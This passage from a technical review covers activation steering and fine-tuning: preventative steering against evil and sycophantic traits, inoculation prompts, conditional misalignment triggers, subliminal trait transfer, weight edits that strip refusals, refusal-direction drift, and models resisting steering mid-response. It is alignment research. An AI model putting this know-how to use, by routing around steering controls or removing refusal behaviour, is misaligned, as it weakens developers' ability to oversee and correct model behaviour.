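| "Evil" prompts | 0.0023 | 3.36 | +2.2 |

The values of C are small because the activations have thousands of dimensions and v is only one direction. But each value is an average over many tokens, and without a defence the average along a random direction was close to zero.

Prompts made the evil data less surprising to the model, which lowered the loss and left less for the weights to learn. This common explanation of both defences doesn't fit the steering vector at strength 2, which made the data more surprising than it was with no defence.

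The equation w = t − s explains the difference. At low strength, the vector supplies part of the trait in the data, and the loss falls. Once it supplies more than the data contain, the loss rises and training pushes back. For a small change in strength,

dL/dε = Σ ⟨∂L/∂h, v⟩

with the sum running over all steered tokens. The loss therefore reaches its minimum along v exactly where the total push along v changes sign. Grant and colleagues found the minimum near a strength of 0.75, and C crossed zero between 0.5 and 0.75. Protection kept improving well beyond that point.

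These numbers allow a rough test of the equation. If a strength of 0.75 matches the data, undefended training should end 0.75 vectors above the original model, and training at strength 2 should end 1.25 vectors below it (0.75 − 2 = −1.25). The second distance should therefore be 1.7 times the first, but the distances in the table are 5.7 and 7.0, a ratio of only 1.2. The weights compensated less than the equation predicts. The activations still ended below their starting point, as predicted, which would not have happened if the vector had only reduced the change needed in the weights.

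The push also weakened during training. C went from −0.0226 to −0.0040 with the vector present, and from 0.0122 to −0.0041 without a defence. Both runs ended at nearly the same value, as expected if the weights change until the trait in the output matches the data.

### Learning the trait by another path

Grant and colleagues then changed the gradient directly, without any steering. They kept its size along v but forced its sign, at every layer and every token, for one pass through the evil data. Forcing it away from the trait cut the final evil score from 90 to 0.5. Forcing it towards the trait produced a score of 98 even on normal data, where the score would otherwise have been zero. The same changes along a random direction had no effect. The gradient's sign along v therefore influences what the model learns, although forcing it towards the trait also made the model's text much less coherent.

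Deleting the component along v had almost no effect. The model still scored 89.6, so it learned to be evil without any direct push along the "evil" vector. A model needs an alternative path like this to route around steering. Such a path may also explain why the model defended at strength 2 still scored 33, even though its activations along v were lower than the original model's.

Deleting the same component while the vector was on weakened the protection, raising the evil score from 24 to 43. With inoculation prompts, the deletion barely changed the score (1.2 and 1.1). So the shift along v is part of how preventative steering works, while prompts seem to work mostly in some other way. Nobody has yet explained in detail how the prompts work.

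The gradient reversed for six traits in Qwen2.5-7B and for "evil" in three other models. However, the size of the reversal poorly predicts how strong the defence is. The vector for making up facts shifted the gradient strongly but lowered the trait score only from 99 to 86. On Llama-3.1-8B, the prompts brought the evil score down to 0.9, while the vector left it at 56.

### What remains when the prompt is gone

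A low score after training doesn't prove that the trait is absent, because the model may have learned to show it only in contexts that resemble the inoculation prompt. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) notes that inoculation cut emergent misalignment by 75 to 90% in one reinforcement learning experiment, but also finds that the method can leave misalignment that appears only when certain contexts trigger it.

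In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) searched for such triggers in three set-ups. The unwanted trait came back when the system prompt negated the inoculation prompt ("You are not a malicious, evil assistant"), copied its sentence structure, or used some of its key words harmlessly. A developer who tests only with ordinary prompts would not see the trait return.

Hidden associations can't be the whole explanation. If the model only learned to be evil when a cue was present, any cue would work, but Grant and colleagues found that random vectors and unrelated prompts gave little protection. They did see a smaller effect from such associations, since changing the system prompt between training and testing lowered the trait score further.

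The model could also, in principle, learn to behave badly only when the steering vector is present. Users can't add a steering vector to a conversation, so this trigger is harder for them to use than a phrase. Other inputs that change the activations in a similar way might still trigger the behavior, so developers should search for triggers after preventative steering too.

### Why the "evil" vector also protected against sycophancy

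Grant and colleagues also tested each vector against the other trait. They trained models on evil or sycophantic data, using either the evil or the sycophancy vector as a defense during training. The table gives the trait score after training, with the steering strength in brackets.

| Training data | No defence | "Evil" vector | "Sycophantic" vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 91.7 | 44.5 (1.5) | 81.4 (5) |
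| Sycophantic | 94.1 | 59.2 (5) | 56.2 (1.5) |

At strength 5, the "evil" vector protected against sycophancy almost as well as the "sycophantic" vector did at 1.5, but the "sycophantic" vector gave little protection against evil even at 5. The two vectors have similar lengths at the steered layer, so a difference in dose can't explain the asymmetry.

The gradient predicted both results before any fine-tuning. With the "evil" vector at strength 5, training would have pushed the model away from both traits, with C at −0.037 or lower. The "sycophantic" vector reversed the push towards sycophancy, bringing C along that vector to nearly −0.044. But C along the "evil" vector stayed positive at the steered layer, at 0.007, so training would still have moved the model towards evil.

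The source of the asymmetry is less clear. Overlap between the vectors can't explain it alone, because overlap is symmetric. An added vector also passes through all the later layers and changes the model's predictions, and C measures the gradient that the resulting errors produce at the activations. The two vectors evidently cause different errors, but the measurement doesn't show why.

A developer can still use it as a test that takes little compute. Before a long run, the developer could add a candidate vector to the model, compute gradients on a few hundred training examples, and discard the vector if the gradients still push towards the trait. Passing the test doesn't guarantee that a vector will work, as the vector for making up facts showed.

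### Removing a direction instead of adding one

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, deletes unwanted directions while the model trains. For one direction d of length one, the activations become

h′ = h − (hᵀd)d

The component of h′ along d is zero for any weights, and no gradient passes back along d, so the model can't learn to use that direction to fit the data. The developer chooses the directions before training, keeps them fixed, and stops deleting them when training ends.

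Suppose flattery lies along d and the training answers contain a lot of it. Under preventative steering, the vector supplies the flattery and the weights compensate. Under ablation, neither the vector nor the weights can supply flattery along d, so the model must fit the answers another way. Ideally it learns only their useful content, but it could also learn to flatter in a way that doesn't use d.

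*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that the method reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold in two models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Mistral-Small-24B. It also notes that the method takes work for each new model. Someone has to train a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into more interpretable features, and then decide which features are undesirable.

Ablating a direction can accidentally steer the model toward it. Activations have no natural zero point, so a normal model's activations along an "evil" direction might average −3. Setting them to zero would then shift them 3 units toward evil on average, as preventative steering does. Anthropic's team suspected that this was why ablation worked in their own tests on evil and sycophancy.

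In response, the ablation researchers tested the method's two effects separately. One version removed the component from the activations but let gradients through, which resembles steering, and the other removed only the gradient. The steering-like version worked almost as well as the full method in one of their models and not at all in the other. In the model where it failed, removing only the gradient recovered most of the benefit. Ablation seems to work in two ways, and nobody knows what determines which one dominates.

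This seems to conflict with Grant and colleagues' finding that deleting the gradient along the "evil" vector gave no protection, but the choice of directions could explain the difference. The ablation experiments used directions along which ordinary fine-tuning had already changed the activations. Blocking a direction that training would otherwise use should matter more than blocking one that only produces the trait when added. Preventative steering depends less on the choice of direction, since any vector that produces the trait can in principle supply it during training.

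### How the defences compare

Riché and colleagues compared these methods in nine set-ups with several families of models. Every dataset contained a wanted and an unwanted trait. In one, the answers gave dangerous advice on extreme sports and were all in French. A good method would produce a model that answers in French without becoming broadly misaligned. Measuring both traits is a fairer test than counting bad behaviour alone, because a method that prevents all learning would also prevent the bad behaviour.

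Preventative steering used a fixed vector at strength 5 and no vector at the test. It and inoculation prompting gave the best trade-offs among the existing methods, and concept ablation fine-tuning did less well on average. The worst was a penalty on changes in the model's output. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) writes this penalty as

L = L(data) + λ D(new model, original model)

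where D measures how far the two models' predictions differ. It works like an effort penalty on the weights, and it discourages wanted changes along with unwanted ones.

Prompts did badly in three cases where they couldn't bring out the unwanted trait. In the first, the dataset was in French written in a cipher, and no instruction could make the untrained model use the cipher. In the second, safety training had taught the model to refuse requests for hate speech. In the third, the model had no instruction training and followed prompts unreliably. Preventative steering worked well in two of the three cases.

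Riché and colleagues also proposed replacing the vector with a low-rank adapter. They train the adapter on the unwanted trait, freeze it, attach it while a second adapter learns from the mixed data, and then discard the first. The simplest version suppressed unwanted traits most strongly and left the fewest triggers, but it retained less of the wanted trait than preventative steering or prompting did. Versions with an adjustable first adapter retained more of the wanted trait but suppressed unwanted traits less. A frozen adapter with random weights of the same overall size gave no protection, so disturbing the model isn't enough to prevent it from learning the unwanted trait. The error margins were wide, and the ranking may not hold for other tasks.

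### Steering towards correct answers

Chen and colleagues used fixed vectors to help models learn during supervised fine-tuning, where a model has to imitate answers that differ in style from its own. The vector is the difference between the model's activations on the reference answers and its activations on its own answers. Adding it during training makes the reference answers look more like something the model would write.

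The smallest model (Qwen2.5-1.5B) improved from 58.8% to 62.8% correct on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, averaged over three runs. The gain was much larger when the references came from a teacher model that writes long chains of reasoning, with accuracy on harder maths problems rising from 18.1% to 33.5%. There was no clear gain on programming tasks. The vector for those tasks pointed partly away from programs that pass their tests (a cosine of −0.45), so it probably captured the style of the reference code rather than its correctness.

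The experimenters tested these models with the vector removed, so the gains are stored in the weights. Putting the vector back made the trained model worse. The harm was more obvious when they added it to a normally trained model, whose accuracy on GSM8K fell from 59.1% to 44.4%.

Chen and colleagues think the vector supplies mainly style and format, leaving the weights to learn what makes answers correct. Two measurements support this. Without the vector, training moved the activations partly along the vector's direction. With the vector on, training changed them almost at right angles to it (a cosine of about −0.05), so the weights neither absorbed the vector nor counteracted it. The equation w = t − s also gives almost no change along the vector when s is about equal to t, because almost nothing in that direction remains to be learned.

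The equation also explains why one variant failed. When the experimenters gradually reduced the steering strength to zero during training, accuracy on GSM8K was 58.1%, slightly below ordinary fine-tuning. As s shrinks to zero, w = t − s returns to t, so the weights learn what the vector had been supplying.

Another variant came close to real co-adaptation. Every 200 training steps, which is about four times in a run, the experimenters measured the gap again on the current model and replaced the vector. Suppose the new vector always supplies a fixed share κ of the remaining gap, so that s = κ(t − w). Then the training update becomes

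w ← w + a(1 − κ)(t − w)

which stops only at w = t. The vector shrinks as the model learns, and after enough training the model ends where ordinary fine-tuning would have taken it. The measured accuracy was 60.2%, between 59.1% for ordinary fine-tuning and 61.1% for the fixed vector. This is the order one would expect, but it is weak evidence. Another run with a fixed average vector scored 62.9%, so differences of a point may be chance.

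In reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues never added the vector to the activations. They used a fixed vector, the average difference between correct and wrong answers, to rank the model's wrong answers. A wrong answer received the advantage

A + λz

where A is its usual GRPO advantage, λ is 0.1, and z measures how closely its activations resemble those of correct answers, compared with the rest of its group. A group of eight wrong answers, which normally teaches nothing, then provides a signal.

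The benefit was small. Average accuracy on GSM8K over three runs rose from 77.6% to 78.1%, less than the variation between runs, although single runs with a Llama model showed larger gains. The model has no push to compensate for, and nothing has to be removed after training, but the model could exploit the method by learning to make its wrong answers resemble correct ones internally without getting more of them right.

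### Absorbing a vector from steered answers

A model trained on answers from another, steered model can learn the steering vector even if the answers seem unrelated to it. Researchers first observed this as a puzzling effect called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. A student model fine-tuned only on those numbers also came to prefer owls.

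*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains this as absorption. An instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's activations by a roughly constant vector, which slightly changes the numbers the teacher writes. The student starts from the same weights as the teacher, so the easiest way to imitate those numbers is to learn the same shift.

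The experimenters trained a student on 10,000 number lists, filtered to remove any reference to the animal. During training, the shift in the student's activations pointed increasingly in the same direction as the teacher's vector. For students of an ordinary teacher, the similarity stayed near 0.1. Undoing the learned shift along that one direction removed more than half of the student's new preference. When the experimenters instead removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student learned almost nothing about the animal.

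They then left out the instruction and steered teachers directly with fixed vectors, including random ones. The unsteered students learned an aligned shift in every case. A student's behaviour changed visibly only if adding the vector to the original model also had a visible effect. This held for the animals too, and four animals whose vectors didn't affect the model's stated preferences did not transfer at all.

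This absorption was weaker and less consistent when the experimenters trained all the weights instead of a low-rank adapter, and the animal preferences failed to transfer. They also failed to transfer with plain gradient descent, even when the student fitted the data about as well. The signal along the vector is small but consistent, and a few parameters with very large gradients overwhelmed it. Adam, the optimiser most developers use, avoids this by scaling each parameter's update separately. Transfer between different models was weak because much of a vector's effect on unrelated text is specific to the model.

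If the company saves the steered model's answers and later fine-tunes the same model on them with steering off, the plain style may enter the weights. If it does, and the controller then resumes at its old strength, the answers will be plainer than intended. Filtering the answers for flattery would not reliably keep the style out of the weights, since the lists of numbers never mentioned animals. Blank and colleagues found the strongest effects with low-rank adapters, which are also a common way to fine-tune with limited compute.

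Zhang and colleagues aimed to make the model absorb the effect of steering by generating new steered answers at every step of reinforcement learning. They derived a fixed steering vector from 200 pairs of answers that a stronger model had rewritten in contrasting styles. In one task, they wanted explanations suited to experts. The original Qwen3-4B scored 26 on a scale of expertise and answered 44% of the questions correctly. After training, and without the vector, it scored 64 and answered 75% correctly. Rewarding expert style without steering raised the expertise score only to 31, because the model rarely wrote such explanations and training had few good examples to reinforce.

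The method also helped a model resist misleading hints from users, raising its accuracy on questions with such hints from 24% to 64%. Training can avoid the runaway that the simple arithmetic predicts, because the reward still depends on correct answers and a penalty limits how far the model may move from the original.

Zhang and colleagues also added the same vector to copies of the model saved at different stages of training. The steered answers became steadily more expert, and they conclude that the vector remained effective as the weights changed. But training itself was making the model's answers more expert, so the steered score could have risen even if direction drift had weakened the vector's effect. Scoring each saved copy with and without the vector would separate the vector's effect from that of training.

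## What further training does to steering already in place

Training a model can change how well an external steering vector works, but it doesn't change the vector itself. Developers can also write steering into the weights before they release a model. Unlike preventative steering, which ends when training ends, this kind of edit is there from the start and is meant to stay, but later training can change the edited weights like any others. For example, if a company writes a plain style into a model's weights and sells the model to a bank, which then fine-tunes it on the bank's own records, the model's answers may no longer be plain.

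### Writing steering into the weights

A matrix W that writes to the residual stream adds Wz to it, where z is the matrix's input. For a direction d of length one, this output has a part along d and a part at right angles to it. Replacing W with

W′ = W + a·ddᵀW

multiplies the part along d by 1 + a and leaves the rest alone. If the matrix adds 4 units along a "brief answers" direction, a = 0.5 turns them into 6. A negative a weakens the behaviour, and a = −1 gives the complete removal of d described earlier. The edited model takes no extra computation to run, and anyone who downloads the weights gets the steering with them.

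An added vector applies the same shift to every input, but this edit only scales what a matrix already writes along d. If the matrix writes nothing along d, the edit has no effect, so the method can strengthen a behavior the model already has but can't add a new one.

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, use the same formula for a patch that an operator can remove without retraining. They extract a safety direction once from an original model and apply the patch to versions that other people have fine-tuned.

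### Five edited models after more training

*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering* is the most direct test of whether such edits last. The researchers edited five open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters: three Llama models, SOLAR-10.7B and Qwen3-14B. One edit made answers shorter, and the other made the models refuse harmful requests less often. Any training that undid the second edit was therefore an improvement.

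To embed the edits, the researchers used complete removal for refusals in the Llama models. In all other cases, they varied the strength from layer to layer, choosing strengths that changed unrelated answers little.

They then trained all the weights of each edited model, once with supervised fine-tuning on about 262,000 general questions and answers, and once with reinforcement learning, in which a separate model scored the answers. They had not chosen the data to undo the edits. By their estimate, about 0.1% of the examples worked against the refusal edit, and comparatively few worked directly against brevity. Their measure of behaviour was

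share of effect kept = (original − after training) / (original − edited)

which is 100% if the edit still has its full effect and zero if the model is back where it started.

| Model | Refusal edit, supervised | Refusal edit, reinforcement | Brevity edit, supervised | Brevity edit, reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 38% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 100% | 118% | 109% |
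| Llama-3-8B | 56% | 101% | 122% | 102% |
| Qwen3-14B | 15% | 98% | 29% | 113% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | −4% | 89% | −3% | 96% |
| Average | 31% | 98% | 73% | 103% |

On average, the refusal edit cut the refusal rate on 100 harmful prompts from 90% to 6%. Supervised training then raised it to 61%, while reinforcement learning left it at 7%. The brevity edit shortened answers from 108 tokens to 61, and they averaged 69 tokens after supervised training and 59 after reinforcement learning. Five repeats of one run gave refusal rates between 13% and 16%, so random variation between training runs can't explain the large differences.

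The researchers also trained the unedited models. Supervised training raised their average refusal rate only from 90% to 94%. Reinforcement learning left their answers at 96 tokens, so most of the edited models' brevity comes from the edit.

These controls show that SOLAR's refusal edit still had an effect after further training. Refusals in the edited model returned to 62%, close to the original 60%, but the same training raised the unedited model to 79%, so the edit was still keeping refusals 17 points lower. For brevity, the researchers reported a control only for reinforcement learning, so the scores above 100% after supervised training may just mean that this training shortens answers.

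This comparison doesn't establish that reinforcement learning disrupts steering less than supervised training does, because the two used different data and the learning rate for reinforcement learning was ten times smaller. The model also had far fewer refusals to learn from during reinforcement learning. In supervised training, 0.1% of the data is about 260 refusals to imitate. The reinforcement learning runs used roughly 107,000 prompts. If 0.1% of those were harmful and the edited model refused 6% of them, it produced only six or seven refusals for the reward to reinforce.

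If the 0.1% estimate is right, a few hundred examples were enough to undo most of the refusal edit. That few were probably enough because the models already had the ability to refuse. The researchers did not vary the number of opposing examples, so the minimum needed is unknown.

### What happened to the edit itself

If training had undone the refusal edit directly, the edited weights would have moved back towards their old values. The researchers checked this in several ways. For each edited matrix, dᵀW is a list of numbers giving how strongly each input writes along d. Complete removal sets the whole list to zero. The first measure compares the list's size before and after:

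ρ = (‖dᵀW(trained)‖ − ‖dᵀW(edited)‖) / (‖dᵀW(original)‖ − ‖dᵀW(edited)‖)

A ρ of 1 would mean the list had regained its original size. Over all 20 runs, ρ averaged 0.004 and never reached 0.02. It averaged only 0.010 in the runs where supervised training restored most of the refusals. The correlation between ρ and the recovery of behaviour was weak and not significant (r = 0.23, p = 0.32).

The second measure is the share of the edit that training cancelled,

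reversal = −⟨U, E⟩ / ‖E‖²

where E is the change made by the edit, U is the change made by training, and ⟨U, E⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. The largest reversal was 0.79%, and the average was 0.09%.

Training changed the weights along d, the edited direction, about 2.9 times as much as along a random direction. But in the six runs with complete removal, the new weights along d had an average cosine of 0.071 with the original ones, an angle of about 86 degrees. So the matrices were again writing slightly along d, but in response to different inputs.

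### Did the models route around the edit?

The behaviour came back while the edit stayed in place, as one would expect if the models had routed around it. The researchers favour this explanation, but they measured the weights and the behaviour, not the activations in between, and other explanations also fit.

A small change in weights can have a large effect if it falls on very active inputs. Suppose a matrix with two inputs, z = (1, 50), originally writes along d with the weights (1, 0), so its output along d is 1. The edit sets the weights to (0, 0), and training then changes them to (0, 0.02). The output along d is now 0 × 1 + 0.02 × 50 = 1, the same as before the edit, yet ρ is only 0.02 and the reversal is zero. These inputs are probably far more lopsided than real ones, but the size of the weight change is realistic. In the runs where supervised training restored refusals, the new weights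 along d averaged about 2% of the size of the originals.

Further training could also reverse a partial edit indirectly. If an edit leaves a tenth of the signal along d, earlier layers could learn to send a stronger signal, and more would get through the edited matrix even though the matrix itself hadn't changed. The researchers acknowledge that their measures would miss this.

In both cases the activations along d recover, which would be compensation rather than routing around. The researchers expect that the old direction no longer controls the recovered refusals, but they did not test this, as they could have by steering along d again after training. So their result is consistent with routing around but doesn't establish it.

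Other work makes routing around the steering more plausible. Grant and colleagues had already shown that a model can learn a trait without being pushed directly along the trait's vector. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier finding by Lee and colleagues that a model trained against toxic text kept the internal vectors that promote toxicity and learned many small offsets that bypass them.

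The closest evidence on refusals comes from *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026). The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three tasks in a row: writing code, summarising German texts and answering science questions. In some runs they mixed 500 safety examples into each task and trained the model either to imitate the safe answers supplied with the examples or to keep its outputs on the examples close to the original model's. Afterwards they extracted each model's own refusal direction and measured how many refusals depended on it.

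In the original Llama, 69% of refusals depended on the direction. The figure was 71% after training to match the original outputs, but only 6% after training on the supplied answers. The model trained on the supplied answers still refused every harmful test prompt, so its refusals had evidently come to rely on something else. The gap between the two training methods was smaller in Mistral (32% and 19%).

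These runs had no steering edit, so Llama was not adapting to one. Ordinary training on refusals was enough to make the refusals independent of the measured direction. The same thing could have happened in the edited models, as a by-product of learning to refuse rather than a response to the edit. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tested only one layer per model, on 60 prompts, and point out that the refusals might depend on a different direction or layer.

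### How directions drift

A vector kept outside the model can lose its effect through direction drift, even if training never works against it. Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, measured this drift in chat versions of LLaMA2, LLaMA3 and Qwen2 with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model for ten epochs (passes through the data) on about 6,700 reasoning problems and 10,000 general dialogues. At several checkpoints, they recomputed the refusal direction in every layer as a difference of means and took its cosine with the original direction. A cosine of 1 means no drift, and 0 means the two directions are perpendicular.

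The direction drifted in all three models. It moved most in the first epoch and more slowly after that, probably because the training loss is highest at the start and produces the largest weight changes. Drift tended to increase with depth in the two LLaMA models. In Qwen2 it was largest in the middle layers but also strong in the deep layers.

If drift is fastest early in training, a check after every epoch may come too late. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) paused training every 400 examples to recompute activations on the same held-out inputs. A controller could re-extract its steering vector on a similar schedule.

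Some directions drift more than others. Du, Li and colleagues compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. The direction for true and false statements stayed much the same and still worked for steering, but the refusal direction changed. A refusal vector from the assistant worked in the earlier model, while one from the earlier model had only limited effect in the assistant. So if the company extracted a flattery vector before a long training run, that vector could fail afterwards even though vectors for other traits kept working.

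Drift can also affect many concepts at once. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) examined CLIP, a model that matches images with text. After standard fine-tuning, a fixed dictionary of features described the activations less accurately than their average did, and about 80% of the original concepts were gone.

### What a fixed vector loses

*RefusalGuard* (2026) distinguishes two changes that fine-tuning can cause. The activations can move away from the region linked to a behaviour, or the region can rotate. If only the activations have moved, a controller can keep its old vector and adjust the strength, but if the region has rotated, adjusting the strength causes side effects.

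Suppose the old vector and the new direction have a cosine of 0.6. A push of 10 along the old vector then gives 10 × 0.6 = 6 along the new direction and 10 × √(1 − 0.6²) = 8 at right angles to it. If only the part along the new direction affects flattery, the company's 25-point reduction shrinks to 15, and the score rises from 35 to 45. The controller then raises the strength to 16.7, which restores the effect on flattery but increases the push at right angles from 8 to 13.3.

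| Cosine | Push of 10: along | Push of 10: across | Strength needed for 10 along | Resulting push across |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 9.8 | 2.0 | 10.2 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 9.0 | 4.4 | 11.1 | 4.8 |
| 0.6 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 16.7 | 13.3 |
| 0.18 | 1.8 | 9.8 | 55.6 | 54.6 |

The sideways push appears well before the loss of effect becomes obvious. At a cosine of 0.9, the vector has lost a tenth of its effect, which might be mistaken for noise in the flattery score, but it now also produces an unintended push nearly half as strong as the intended one. This unintended push may do nothing, or it may change the tone or accuracy of the answers.

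Real models don't follow this geometry closely. Han and Takahashi measured refusal directions in 20 fine-tuned models, most of them public releases by other developers. Among versions of Llama-3.2-1B, the cosine with the original direction ranged from 0.18 to 1.00. According to the table, their patch should have been nearly useless at 0.18, but it raised that model's average score by 6.5 points on a scale that combines safety, resistance to cyber misuse, willingness to answer harmless requests, and general ability. A model with a cosine of 0.98 lost 1.8 points.

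One reason may be that the model at 0.18 had lost 14 points in fine-tuning and so had much to regain. The patch also used a separate direction for each layer, whereas the cosine came from a single middle layer. In several models, changing the layer or token positions shifted the cosine by about 0.5.

A low cosine can therefore be a sign that the old vector has lost some of its effect, but it doesn't measure how much. Two vectors extracted with different prompts will differ somewhat even without drift, so the company should first measure how much its vector varies within one checkpoint. It can then add the old and new vectors to the current model, one at a time, and compare the flattery scores.

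### Holding the direction in place

Du, Fan and colleagues tried to prevent drift with a penalty during training, which they call a projection constraint. For an activation x and the original refusal direction r, the projection is z = rᵀx. The training loss becomes

L = L(data) + α Σ |z(now) − z(start)|

with the sum running over all layers and all tokens of the training answers. The penalty does not fix the direction itself. It discourages the activations from moving along it, in either direction, and leaves them free to change in every other way.

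A light constraint (α of 0.1 or 0.2) can run throughout training. Alternatively, a strong constraint (α of 1 or 2) can run only during an initial warm-up, when drift is fastest, with ordinary training afterward. The researchers also tried adding 1,000 safety examples to the data. The table gives the share of harmful prompts that succeeded, including prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards.

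| Model | Before training | Ordinary training | Light constraint | Strong warm-up | Strong warm-up and safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 | 6.1% | 61.2% | 28.8% | 20.5% | 12.9% |
| LLaMA3 | 5.7% | 71.3% | 62.7% | 37.9% | 9.2% |
| Qwen2 | 18.9% | 69.1% | 36.3% | 33.5% | 17.6% |

Accuracy on the reasoning task stayed within about a point of ordinary training in all these versions. The recomputed directions also stayed closer to the originals, especially in the deep layers. Constraining only the last layer worked less well, leaving LLaMA2 at 48.3%.

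A strong constraint throughout training reduced harmful answers further but made the gain in reasoning smaller, since it also blocks useful changes in the activations. The warm-up avoids that loss but adds about four epochs for the LLaMA models and sixteen for Qwen2, on top of the usual ten. Adding the safety examples roughly halved the length of the warm-up.

Du, Fan and colleagues conclude that drift is one of the causes of unsafe behaviour after fine-tuning. The experiments support this but don't isolate the effect of drift, because the penalty holds the activations in place as well as the refusal direction, and either could explain the benefit. A comparison with an equally strong penalty along a random direction would show how much of the benefit depends on the refusal direction.

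The company could use the same penalty to keep its flattery vector valid during training, but it would then need a second way to measure flattery, because training against a reading of a model's internals can make the reading less informative.

### Incidental drift and rewarded change

Learning from the reasoning problems and dialogues did not appear to require any change in how the models refuse, so their refusal directions moved only as a side effect. This drift does not help the models meet the training objective, so preventing it should do little harm to their performance on the training task. The nearly unchanged reasoning scores are consistent with this.

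Training can also reward harmful compliance directly. Du, Fan and colleagues repeated the LLaMA2 experiment with 100 extra examples that complied with harmful requests. The light constraint had cut the rate of successful attacks by 32 percentage points in the ordinary run, but with these examples it cut the rate by only 11 points, from 67% to 56%. The strong warm-up still lowered it to 40%, or to 15% with the safety examples. One would expect this if the data kept pushing the model towards compliance and the constraint blocked only part of that push.

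The amount of rotation does not indicate which kind of change occurred, or even whether the behaviour got better or worse. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured both rotation and the share of harmful requests the models complied with, averaged over three task orderings.

| Training | Mistral: cosine with original | Mistral: harmful requests met | Llama: cosine with original | Llama: harmful requests met |
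|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 52.1% | 1.00 | 5.8% |
| Tasks only | 0.74 | 69.6% | 0.89 | 38.3% |
| Tasks and supplied safe answers | 0.72 | 1.0% | 0.83 | 1.2% |
| Tasks and matching the original outputs | 0.98 | 46.7% | 0.99 | 4.9% |

In Mistral, training on the tasks alone and training with the supplied answers rotated the direction by almost the same angle, but harmful compliance rose in one case and nearly disappeared in the other. The safest model also refused 66% of difficult but harmless requests, up from 13%. Training to match the original outputs preserved the direction almost perfectly, along with most of Mistral's original tendency to comply.

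A controller needs to respond differently to the two kinds of change. If the bank's data are neutral about flattery, periodically re-extracting the vector should be enough to restore its effect. If the data reward flattery, a new vector will point in the right direction for the current model, but training will keep counteracting it, so the bank would also have to change the data or the reward.

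## Recovery from steering within a single response

The edited models in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering* regained their old behaviour through further training, but a model can also counter steering while its weights stay fixed. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. If steering pushes an answer off course, the input then contains both the user's question and the off-course text, and the mismatch between them can change what the model writes next.

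The earlier arithmetic treated the steered output as w + s, the contributions of the weights and of steering. Within a response there is a third term,

y = w + s + c

where c is the contribution of the text written so far. During an answer, w and s stay fixed and only c changes. Suppose the company's model starts an answer at a steered flattery score of 35, writes something curt, apologises for it, and ends the answer at 50. By then c has grown to 15. The next customer opens a new conversation with c at zero, so that answer begins at 35 again. If the weights had compensated for the vector, every answer would begin at a higher score. Recovery in context leaves no trace in the model, although it can last through a long conversation, because earlier answers stay in the input.

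### Steering towards irrelevant concepts

The main evidence on how often this happens comes from McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They gave five models 38 everyday questions, such as how to organise a closet or calculate a probability, and steered each answer towards an unrelated concept. They call recovery while the steering continues "endogenous steering resistance", because it comes from the model itself.

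The steering vectors came from sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a model's activations from a few directions at a time, drawn from a large dictionary. The dictionary entries are called latents, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as cooking terms. The experimenters added one latent's direction to the residual stream at every token. They excluded latents that were already active in normal answers to the question, as well as abstract ones, because drift towards an abstract concept is harder to spot.

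Another model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, split each response wherever the text explicitly started over, and scored each attempt out of 100 on how well it answered the question and avoided the steered concept. Latents differ in how strongly they affect a model, so the experimenters calibrated the steering strength for each one until first attempts averaged 30. Without steering, answers averaged about 88 to 92. A response counted as a recovery if it restarted and then scored higher than its first attempt, so the count excludes responses that drifted back to the question without explicitly starting over.

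In one example, Llama-3.3-70B had to explain how to calculate a probability while steering pushed it towards the topic of body positions. It wrote about standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again. The judge gave the first attempt 0 and the second 75. The second attempt still contained a stray reference to a law of optics, which the experimenters attribute to the steering still being active.

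Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses and recovered in 3.8% (about 185). The other four models (Llama-3.1-8B and three Gemma 2 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters) restarted in at most 1.2% of responses and recovered in less than 1%. No model restarted in 7,892 trials without steering, so steering must have caused the restarts, either directly or through the text it produced.

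Two checks support the result for Llama-3.3-70B. Four other judge models also ranked it well ahead of the other models tested. Steering it with vectors made from its activations on random Wikipedia articles, without an autoencoder, gave a recovery rate of 3.6% across 278 responses.

The comparison between models is weaker. McKenzie and colleagues steered Llama-3.3-70B about 41% of the way through its layers, but three of the four smaller models about 60% of the way through, so the largest model had more layers left in which to process the steering. They chose the layer for Llama-3.3-70B partly because recovery was easier to see there, and they acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of size, architecture and training.

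Recovery peaked at intermediate strengths, slightly below the calibrated level. Weak steering leaves little to correct, and strong steering garbles the correction along with the rest of the text. However, this test used the same strength for all latents, and even at the peak only about 1% of roughly 226 responses recovered (two or three responses), so the peak's position is uncertain. If the pattern holds, it could be a problem for a controller that adjusts ε during a response, because the controller would treat a recovery as a loss of effect and steer harder, which might garble the text.

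McKenzie and colleagues also tried to make recovery more or less frequent in Llama-3.3-70B.

| Condition | Responses with a restart | Responses that restarted and improved |
|---|---|---|
| Steering only | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| Instruction to self-monitor | 31.7% | 14.8% |
| 26 selected latents switched off | 5.5% | 2.8% |
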